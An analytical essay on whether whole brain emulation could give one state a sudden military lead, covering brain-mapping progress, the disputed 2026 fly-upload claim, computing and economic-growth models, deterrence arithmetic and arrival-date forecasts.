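# Whole brain emulation, the military balance of power and the incentives for war

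## What brain emulation is and why it might lead to war

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working software model of it. The running software is called an emulation, though some writers say "upload" or "em". An emulation of a physicist's brain should remember what the physicist remembered and do physics about as well. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human, a mouse or, despite a famous announcement in March 2026, a fly.

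The worry is that the first state with working emulations could run many copies of its best engineers, officers and weapons designers for the price of the computers. Its military power might then grow so fast that the threat of retaliation no longer restrained it, and it might attack because it expected to win with few losses. A rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could. Very few people have written about emulations and war together, so testing the argument requires drawing on neuroscience, work on AI and a much older literature on why states fight.

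### Scans, neurons and computers

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters to an army because war consists largely of situations nobody has recorded, and a commander who relies on a copy of a colonel needs it to act as the colonel would in them.

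Building an emulation takes a brain scan, a model of how neurons work, and computing power. Current scanning methods work only on dead brains. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

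To run an emulation, researchers need not only a map of the brain's wiring but also the rules by which each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and the rules by which connections change as the brain learns. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the wiring leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) and the electrical properties of the cell. Researchers try to fill these gaps with recordings from living animals, but the recordings are limited. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and simultaneously. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, the best figure is about half.

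Computing power looks like the easiest of the three. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who built a statistical model of when emulation might arrive, put it first on his list of conditions. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) argues that the field is now held back by a lack of data, not of computing power. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI. It simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. But the group had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and given each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one, so the run tested the computing system and did not emulate any actual person's brain.

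If the data needed for brain emulation come last, the computers will already exist when emulation first works, and a state could run many emulations, or very fast ones, almost at once. This hardware overhang is one reason to think that a state could suddenly gain a military lead.

### What a state could do with a mind in a file

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) starts from the observation that software is easy to copy. It takes about thirty years to produce one good weapons engineer, but an emulated engineer could become a thousand as soon as there were enough machines to run them. The copies would diverge as their experiences differed. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, whereas armies have to work hard to get people to risk their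 lives.

An operator could also save a copy of an emulation's state and restart from the saved copy if the running version were lost. The restarted emulation would be missing only the time since the copy was made. An emulation might also run faster than a brain. At ten times the speed, it would do ten years of thinking in one calendar year, but physical processes such as cooling steel and test flights would take as long as before.

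Emulations would not age. This could lock in a society's values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government, according to *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Emulations are also a risk to their owner because thieves can copy the files. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that open publication of the technology would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many brains and without any particular person's memories. If so, a military could not use them to copy its best cryptographer, and would get something closer to a new recruit.

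### Which brains scientists have mapped

A worm was the first animal to have its nervous system mapped, in 1986, and about ten complete worm maps now exist. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. The largest whole-brain map so far, from September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. AI did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

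Beyond the fly, the maps are only partial. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and Schons expected one finished map during 2026. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report a reconstruction of a similarly sized piece of human brain, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

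A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's and 30 million times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a whole human brain to cost a billion dollars.

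### The fly that Eon Systems announced

On 8 March 2026, the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the graph of connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections estimated from synapse counts, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding next to an animation of a digital brain. If the claim had held up, it would have mattered well beyond flies, because it would have suggested that wiring is nearly enough to emulate a brain and that the hardest data to collect are optional.

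The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switched on the matching sensory neurons in a brain model that other researchers had published in 2024. The model ran for 15 milliseconds. Software then read a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain, translated their activity into orders like "turn left" or "groom", and passed these to a ready-made model of a fly's body. The body's movement changed its sensations, and the loop began again.

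But the body model already had walking built in. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the leg movements, and Eon modelled none of them. A three-line script that made the body groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon described the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" in a later technical post, which far fewer people read than the headline.

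The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, argues in its statement *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that task performance was the wrong test. It says the test should be whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, which the demonstration did not show either way. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon privately, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him calling this his most important advice and saying it went unheeded.

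Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a parody. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a virtual fly, trained a layer of artificial neurons between the two, and got the fly to walk. The result is good evidence that a walking fly on a screen proves little about the brain behind it, but weaker evidence about Eon's system, which the company built differently. The journal's reviewers noted that the worm circuit may have contributed a real rhythm, since worms move rhythmically, and that the study lacked the obvious check of swapping in a random network.

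Some of the work holds up despite the criticism. The brain model that Eon borrowed can predict which neurons respond to a taste of sugar, using only wiring and one crude rule, and connecting it to a body in a closed loop was useful engineering. The male fly map of September 2026 now supplies the missing nerve cord, which Mineault calls a potential game changer for simulations. He also looked into the amateur demonstrations that followed and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. He found that one of them, a fly that played a video game, had learned a single music track and barely used its eyes.

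Millions of people saw the claim, but specialists needed to know how the parts fitted together before they could judge it. Governments might learn from this, because an intelligence service assessing a rival's secret programme would have less information than a blog post provides.

### How far off a human brain is

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that the first human one will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. Both estimates assume success with a smaller brain first. He says that either could cost up to ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

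AI has already brought brain emulation closer in one respect. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking the traces for a mouse brain by hand would cost $7–21 billion, against $200–300 million for taking the images, and a Google tool has since cut that kind of labour by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts that such gains will carry through the whole process, because the tissue still has to soak, swell and sit under a microscope, and software can't speed up the chemistry. That is a fair reason to expect a delay even with excellent AI, but not to trust a forecast of any particular decade. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that Stanford announced a plan in November 2026 for a "digital twin" of the human brain, with five years of data collection ahead. A model trained on brain data in this way sounds closer to a simulation than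 to an emulation.

### Advanced AI came first

AI systems that are not based on scanned brains already do a good deal of skilled mental work, so emulations will not be the first powerful digital minds. These systems also share most of the properties that make emulations sound dangerous, because their owners can copy, save and restart them and run them fast. The argument about emulations and war therefore matters only if emulations arrive and still add something to what AI already provides.

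There is a strong case that emulations would add very little to what AI can do. The human brain evolved under constraints that chip designers don't face, and a faithful emulation would inherit all its inefficiencies. Schons estimates that one human-scale model would probably fill a large data centre, and the same machines could run a great many AI systems instead. 80,000 Hours concedes that emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI. If emulating a human brain is also decades away, AI may have changed the balance of power long before the first emulation is ready for military use.

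On the other hand, a government that hesitates to let an AI system command weapons might trust a copy of an officer it has known for twenty years, since an emulation might inherit human motives and people have long practice in reading other people. 80,000 Hours gives this argument but adds that the motives might not survive in such a strange environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Politics could matter more than trust. If governments agreed to halt AI development for fear of losing control of it, emulation would become the obvious remaining route to fast digital labour.

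AI has considerably weakened the claim that emulations would make a state uniquely strong, because AI can also replace a country's workers. But it has hardly weakened the claim that emulations would change what a state fears, because AI cannot bring back citizens who die. A government whose leaders, or whose whole population, existed as saved copies in deep bunkers might view a nuclear exchange differently from any government so far.

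### Deterrence and the balance of power

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by making sure it would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. States protect their missiles by putting them in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos. A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy or disable a state's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

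The balance of power is an older idea that doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. It is a distribution of military strength in which no state can dominate the others, either because the strongest states are roughly equal or because weaker states would unite against any state that tried. A new technology upsets the balance when one side acquires it early and gains a lot of military strength from it.

Strategic stability is a narrower condition, in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build arms. It can hold even when power is very unequal. A country with a tenth of its rival's wealth is still very dangerous to attack as long as nobody can find its nuclear-armed submarines. Likewise, a state that led in emulation could become far richer and better armed than everyone else and still find war too dangerous.

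### When war would pay

The whole argument comes down to a comparison that applies to any war, with or without emulations. War pays for a state when

**p × G > C**

Here p is the chance of winning, G is the gain from victory, and C is the expected cost, including defeat and retaliation. G and C are measured relative to what the state would have had at peace.

It helps to open up C:

**C = F + (1 − p) × D + r × R**

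F is the cost of the fighting itself, D is the further loss if the state is defeated, r is the chance that nuclear retaliation gets through, and R is the damage it would do. As an invented example, suppose victory is worth 100 and the chance of winning is 90 per cent, while F is 5, D is 200, r is 10 per cent and R is 1,000. Then p × G is 90 and C is 5 + 20 + 100 = 125, so the state would expect to lose more than it gains by going to war.

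Suppose this state acquires emulations. If they only make its armies invincible, raising p to 1, the gain is 100 and the cost is still 105, so war is still not worthwhile. If p instead stays the same but emulated analysts find most of the enemy's submarines, cutting r to 1 per cent, the cost drops to 35 and the gain far exceeds it. If the submarines stay hidden but saved copies cut R, the damage from retaliation, from 1,000 to 500, the cost is 75 and the gain again exceeds it. With numbers anything like these, a conventional lead matters much less than r and R, so showing that emulations make a state strong is not enough to show that they make it dangerous to a nuclear rival.

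The words "relative to peace" also matter, most of all for the follower, the state that gets emulations later. If it expects the leader to dominate it within three years, peace is already a losing position. Victory now is worth more because it includes escaping that future, and the follower loses less by defeat because it expected to lose much of what it has anyway. A war begun for this reason is called a preventive war, and it can look attractive even to a state with quite poor odds of winning.

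War need not follow even when the inequality holds. In the example with the exposed submarines, war is worth 90 − 35 = 55 to the leader. If the follower offers concessions worth 60, the leader does better by accepting them, and the follower may well prefer making them to fighting a war it would probably lose. For war to break out, the leader must stand to gain from fighting and the deal must fail, for instance because nobody believes that the stronger side will keep its word once it is stronger still.

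## How emulated minds would become military power

A single working emulation would give a state one more engineer, at high cost. The state would need enough computers to run ten thousand of them, and test ranges, factories and power stations to turn their work into missiles or submarine detectors. It could gain a sudden military lead only if it did all of this quickly.

### How many minds a state could run

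The number of emulations that a state can run at once is

**N = C / (k × s)**

C is the available computing power, in operations per second. k is the computing power one emulation needs to run at human speed, and s is the speed-up, or how many times faster than a human brain the emulation runs.

Suppose C is 10²² operations a second. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a unit of AI hardware, does roughly 10¹⁵, so C would require about ten million of them. The whole world had the equivalent of just over 15 million in January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing.

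Nobody knows k, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an emulation has to include. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, takes a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ from the field's 2008 roadmap. Here is what ten million chips would hold at four of the roadmap's levels of detail:

| What the software models | k | Minds at human speed | Minds at a hundredfold speed |
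|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Single neurons that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 100 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 1 | none |
| Chemistry inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | none | none |

So the same machines might run ten thousand weapons designers or only one. The specialists behind the roadmap leaned towards the electrical level, which would allow one. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing power of civilisations, counts 10¹⁶ operations a second as one "brain-equivalent". At that rate the machines could run a million minds, but the paper offers the figure only as a rough yardstick, not as an estimate of what an emulation would need.

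The Fudan brain model of 2024 allows a crude check. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed on 14,000 processors, so full speed would take about 1.7 million, and a full set of synapses would take five to ten times that many. Better software would lower the number, perhaps by a lot, but running one mind on this much hardware is far from running ten thousand.

The formula also leaves out memory. By the roadmap's figures, a brain emulated with simple firing neurons takes up about 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one mind would need 100,000 chips to hold it, though only 1,000 to do the arithmetic. Ten million chips would then hold 100 minds, not the 10,000 that the arithmetic alone would allow. Running a mind faster takes no more memory, so each of the 100 could in principle use the spare computing power to run 100 times as fast.

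It is less clear whether emulations could run much faster than humans in practice. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a world run by emulations, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation stays proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed. Sotala is more cautious, because extra processors help only with work that can be split among them. The evidence so far favours Sotala, since 14,000 processors working together could not run the Fudan model anywhere near real time.

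Ten thousand emulated minds running at human speed and a hundred running at 100 times that speed both do 10,000 years of thinking in a year. But the faster minds have an advantage when each step of the work depends on the last, because a fast designer can finish one calculation, learn from it and begin the next while a slow one is still on the first.

A government would also have to get hold of the chips. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If emulating one mind takes 10¹⁸ operations per second and memory is not a constraint, that is enough for about 1,700 minds. A state that commandeered these machines would have to switch off the AI systems already running on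 them, so its net gain would be the value of the minds minus the value of those systems.

### Three jobs for an emulation

Emulations could start soonest on military work already done at a desk, such as reading intercepted messages, planning supply routes, breaking into networks and steering drones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains how a small advantage in planning could suddenly become a large one. Some military moves look good for several steps and then turn out to be traps. A staff that can look far enough ahead to see such traps can set them for an enemy who can't. The argument is about AI and remains theoretical, but it would apply equally to a planning staff that had a hundred hours for every hour the enemy had.

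Emulations might be easier for an army to absorb than AI, because an emulated staff officer would already know the procedures, the jargon and whom to call. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it, and compared an army that fails at this to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. But a state would still need enough equipment for its emulations to operate, and one with five hundred drones would have little use for ten thousand emulated drone pilots.

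A state could also use emulations for weapons research, where they might do more to change the balance of power. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old rate. Navies plan their submarines on the assumption that sensing will not advance this quickly.

Finally, emulations could make the country richer by doing civilian work, and the state could spend part of the new wealth on arms. This route is the slowest and potentially the most powerful.

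Low cost matters far more for the economic use of emulations than for the other two. Even if k is 10¹⁸, one mind would tie up at least a thousand of the chips that AI companies compete for, at a cost far above any engineer's salary. A defence ministry might well pay that for another copy of its best warhead designer, but no company would pay it for another accountant. A state could therefore run a secret weapons laboratory staffed by emulations for years before emulations noticeably affected its economy.

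### Getting more work out of each copy

People do their best work for only part of the day because they tire, get bored and sleep. Shulman points out that an emulation's operator could avoid nearly all of this by regularly saving the emulation's state and reusing the copy saved when it was working best. The operator would run that copy for each short task, then delete it and start a fresh one on the same computer.

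For longer work, an emulated engineer might first spend three weeks learning the design of a guidance system. The operator would then save a copy, rested and with the whole design in mind, and start it two hundred times, each time to look for a different fault. Shulman thinks this might multiply output "severalfold" on tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, and notes that whatever the copies learn is lost when they are deleted.

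A threefold gain would be valuable to any research program, but it is small next to the uncertainty about k, which spans seven orders of magnitude. Shulman expects more from experiments in training. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. Unlike the one-time gain from fresh copies, these gains would accumulate. But experiments on this scale require plenty of computing power, so they favor states that already have it.

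Copies also share their blind spots. Hanson conceded in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because its members think too much alike. Two hundred copies of one engineer would be very good at checking a long list of known faults, but worse at finding faults that engineer tends to overlook. The method also relies on copies accepting deletion, so it depends on their loyalty as much as their productivity.

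### Hanson's fast economy

Hanson's argument begins with wages. If a copy of an emulated contract lawyer could earn more than its computer costs, the lawyer can borrow the money for the computer, make the copy and let it repay the loan from its earnings. One lawyer willing to do this repeatedly is enough to push wages for the whole profession down to the lowest amount that any copy will accept. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware.

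The same copying would speed up growth. Today, a company that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work them, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before. In an emulation economy, as Hanson explains in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), factories can make workers as fast as machines, so the shortage disappears.

He put numbers on the idea in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which covers any machine that can replace a worker. The model's production equation is

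**Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ**

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each. Once machine minds are cheap enough to compete with people, they count as part of L. Write a for the yearly growth of technology, h for that of the human population and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's growth rate is then

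- without machine minds: (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)
- with machine minds: (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered cautious: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1 per cent, h = 1.5 per cent, and computers that halve in price every two years, which makes c about 35 per cent. With these values, the first formula gives growth of 2.1 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and the second gives 10.4 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year. Output would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

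Growth rises for two reasons. The top of the fraction increases because workers now get cheaper as fast as computers do, and the bottom shrinks because the economy can reinvest its output in workers as well as machines. But nearly all of the increase depends on c, the rate at which computers get cheaper. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the second formula would give 1 / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, no better than the ordinary economy in the example.

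The doubling time also depends on other assumptions. If people insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months. If all the exponents are a fifth larger, it falls below six months. The model also assumes that new machines start work as soon as somebody pays for them.

The better-known claim that an emulation economy would double in weeks or months rests partly on economic history, not on this model. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Hanson concludes that another such change would bring a doubling time of a week to a month, but his figures imply three weeks to three months. Two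 past transitions are also a weak basis for a forecast, and the pattern gives no reason to think that emulation would cause the third.

The other source is Hanson's estimate that factories take a few weeks to produce their own weight in goods. This probably understates how long they would take to reproduce themselves, since a tonne of machine tools takes longer to make than a tonne of most other things.

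The economists Trammell and Korinek support part of this. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but that wages could rise or fall depending on factors such as the importance of natural resources. The military argument depends much more on growth, and especially its speed, than on wages. An economy that doubles every 18 months is 1.6 times as large after a year, while one that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large. Shulman's warning that emulations could quickly give one nation a preponderance of economic and military power assumes doubling times of "perhaps weeks", and it is much weaker if doubling takes 18 months.

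### Tests, factories and electricity

Suppose that a share f of a weapons programme is thinking, which emulations can do s times faster, and the rest is physical work that goes on at its old pace. The programme then takes

**(1 − f) + f/s**

of the time it took before. Sotala gives the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, for computer programs that run on many processors. If f is 0.8 and s is 1,000, the result is 0.2008, so a ten-year programme takes two years. It is only about five times faster although the designers think a thousand times faster, because the two years of casting, assembling and test-firing remain. If half the programme is physical, no speed-up can do better than halve the time.

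Together with the formula for N, this suggests that extreme speed is a poor use of computers. A state that can run 10,000 minds at human speed could instead run 1,000 at ten times human speed and finish the programme 3.6 times faster, or run ten at a thousand times human speed and finish five times faster. If the programme would take ten years at human speed, going from 1,000 minds to ten would cut the staff by 99 per cent and save about nine and a half months.

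Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing, which is possible only if at least 90 per cent of the work can be sped up. That share seems high for a field that requires building a sensor, putting it in the sea and waiting for a submarine.

The share f isn't fixed, though. Designers with time to spare could simulate more and test less, or build twenty prototypes and test them all in one month. Two years of testing might then produce a much better weapon, or a dozen different ones. In some fields, almost nothing physical has to be built or tested. An attack on a computer network consists of code, and the attackers can test it on copies of the target's software. Emulations would therefore probably give a state an advantage in hacking and intelligence well before better missiles, and better missiles well before a larger fleet.

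A larger fleet needs factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note on AI, describes how physical production might catch up with abundant mental labour. At first, expert minds would direct human workers through cameras and headsets. Forethought guesses that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold. The estimate looks optimistic, because it assumes that advice can bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best ones. But the method needs no new machines, and a government at war could order its arms factories to try it.

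After that, growth would depend on robots that build robots. Forethought estimates that a robot costing $100,000 could do $240,000 worth of work a year by working day and night, paying for itself in five months. But the robots need factories, which take one to two years to build. Allowing for this and for cheap mental labour, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year with today's technology. As a check, it notes that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years before any improvement in management.

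Forethought's doubling time of a year is a more believable starting point than Hanson's few weeks because it includes the time to build the factory. Forethought expects the doubling time to fall as robots get cheaper, eventually to days or weeks, but its evidence is how fast rats and fruit flies breed. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Computing hardware is a real example of a fast industrial build-up. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling in under eight months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. If emulation worked tomorrow, the number of minds could grow at about this rate without any help from the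 minds themselves. This is very fast for heavy industry but far slower than doubling every month.

Electricity supply may slow this buildup. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, an emulation with a k of 10¹⁸ would use about 700 kilowatts, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that solar power also limits growth, because a factory that runs on solar panels can't double before it has collected the energy to make more panels. Power stations are also large, visible and hard to move, which would make it harder for a state to arm in secret.

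### What AI has done so far

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are the closest thing to emulated workers that anyone has observed. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times the text of all the books ever written in a single day. Yet in February 2026 they judged that output on this scale had not changed the foundations of any nation's power.

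One possible reason is that the systems were not capable enough. Another is that people may not have worked out how to use them. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came later, after they had rearranged their factories.

The AI systems were already good at programming and some advanced mathematics, and they forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Progress had been fastest on problems with a clear right answer. Much of weapons design involves such problems, since a program can check whether a wing will hold or a code will break. Other parts have no such check, such as deciding which weapon will matter in ten years, or whether a strange test result is a fault in the missile or in the instruments. Pruet and colleagues also found very few measurements of how much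 AI speeds up science as a whole, so even the best-placed observers were largely guessing about its effect on military research.

AI agents have become much more capable since February, which weakens the first explanation. It would be weaker still for emulations, because a faithful copy of an experienced engineer would have that engineer's judgement about problems with no clear answer. The second explanation would apply to emulations almost unchanged. Ten thousand emulated engineers would still need managers to act on their advice, officials to approve their tests and workshops to build their designs, and all of these would still work at human speed unless the state replaced them too.

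## How large the first country's lead would be

Growth driven by emulations would upset the balance of power only if one country had it well before the others. Its lead would depend on how many emulations it could run at the start, how fast their work made the country stronger, and how long its rivals took to catch up.

### Why it matters which technology comes last

Emulating a brain requires enough computing power, a good enough scan and a good enough understanding of neurons. If computing power came last, scientists would run emulated mice and monkeys while they waited for bigger machines, so any government that paid attention would know that human emulation was coming. The first human emulation would use all the computing power its owner could afford, leaving none for a second copy.

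The economist James Miller describes a slow, expensive first emulation in *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008). A group with $300 million rents computers at off-peak hours instead of buying them. If it needs them for only a thousand hours, it can use about $3 billion worth of machines, but its emulation might still take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Such an emulation would be useless for designing weapons, and other governments would have years to prepare before emulations became cheap.

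Now suppose neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, so computers keep getting cheaper while scientists try to work out how synapses change. If the price of computing halves every two years and they succeed 20 years after the first computer able to run an emulation, the money that would once have paid for one emulation will pay for 1,024. This is the hardware overhang, and the leader could use it at once by switching existing machines over to emulations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) makes the same point about AI.

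Shulman and Sandberg developed the argument about AI in a talk that Sandberg (2010) summarises in *Why early singularities are softer*. They thought progress might depend on rare insights that more funding can't speed up, since 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. In that case AI would arrive late and suddenly, and they found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival. Sandberg added that emulation research could be held up by neuroscience in the same way. As one remedy, he suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation would arrive while computing power was still the limiting factor.

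Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because there would be more emulations at the start. Several countries might hold usable scans by the time the software worked, so that no single state would own all the minds. But if brains were scanned long before anyone understood them, more computers would accumulate in the meantime. For the military balance, the advice to develop emulation early seems sounder, since scans are useless to a country without the computers to run them.

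Chips are plentiful in 2026 and brain data are scarce, so a hardware overhang may already be forming. That depends on k, the computing power that one emulation needs. If an emulation has to model the electrical activity in each part of a neuron, ten million AI chips could run only one mind, and hardware might still be the last requirement to be met.

In her reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation. One plausible reason is that a brain model missing a single crucial rule could be useless as an engineer, and then as good as the original once somebody adds the rule. Grace therefore doubts that emulation would arrive more gently than AI, as some people expect. She summarises two reasons for that expectation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered. Emulations might use hardware less efficiently, leaving less of a hardware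 overhang, and they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put odds on these cases. A Monte Carlo model picks its uncertain quantities at random, calculates a result and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs followed these steps:

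1. Pick how much detail an emulation needs, most likely the electrical activity within each neuron, and calculate the computing power required.
2. Pick a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future path for the price of computing, based on past data and levelling off eventually, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 for serious scanning research to begin. Add about ten years for scanning to succeed, and a much more uncertain time for neuroscience.
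5. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation.

In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and 2.4 per cent before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all runs emulation never arrived, because computers stopped improving too soon.

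Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the technology first arrived, since emulations begin to compete with human workers at about one per million dollars. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars bought at most one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical runs stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person alive. Sandberg doubts these extremes, which come from runs where the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. But far smaller numbers would still matter to an army, since at 1,000 emulations per million dollars, a billion-dollar programme could start with a million of them.

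The odds of neuroscience or hardware coming last depend heavily on the data about computer prices. With an older data set, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of runs and hardware in 32 per cent. With steady exponential growth fitted to the long-run trend, the median arrival date for emulation moved to 2115 and hardware usually came last. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should be very sceptical of its predictions.

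One of those guesses, Sandberg's limit of one billion dollars, now looks too low. A government could requisition ten million AI chips, which cost hundreds of billions. A higher limit would bring the hardware date forward and make a sudden arrival more likely than the 43 per cent his main results imply. Sandberg also notes that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after a long period without visible progress, when most people had stopped watching the field.

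### From a head start to a lead

Suppose two countries are equally strong, and each begins to double its strength every T months once it has emulations. The leader starts L months before the follower. After t months the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the follower by 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

**lead = 2^(L/T)**

The time t cancels out, so a follower that grows just as fast never closes the gap, but the gap never widens either. The table shows how many times stronger the leader would be:

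| Doubling time | 2 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 | 280 trillion |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 1 year | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2 | 16 |
| 18 months | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 4 |

A six-month lead is decisive if a country's strength doubles every month and barely noticeable if it doubles every two years. If strength doubles every year, which is Forethought's starting estimate, the leader would be 41 per cent stronger than its rival, and the rival could offset that with a good ally. Doubling every month for four years would make a country 280 trillion times stronger, but it would run out of land, energy or metal first.

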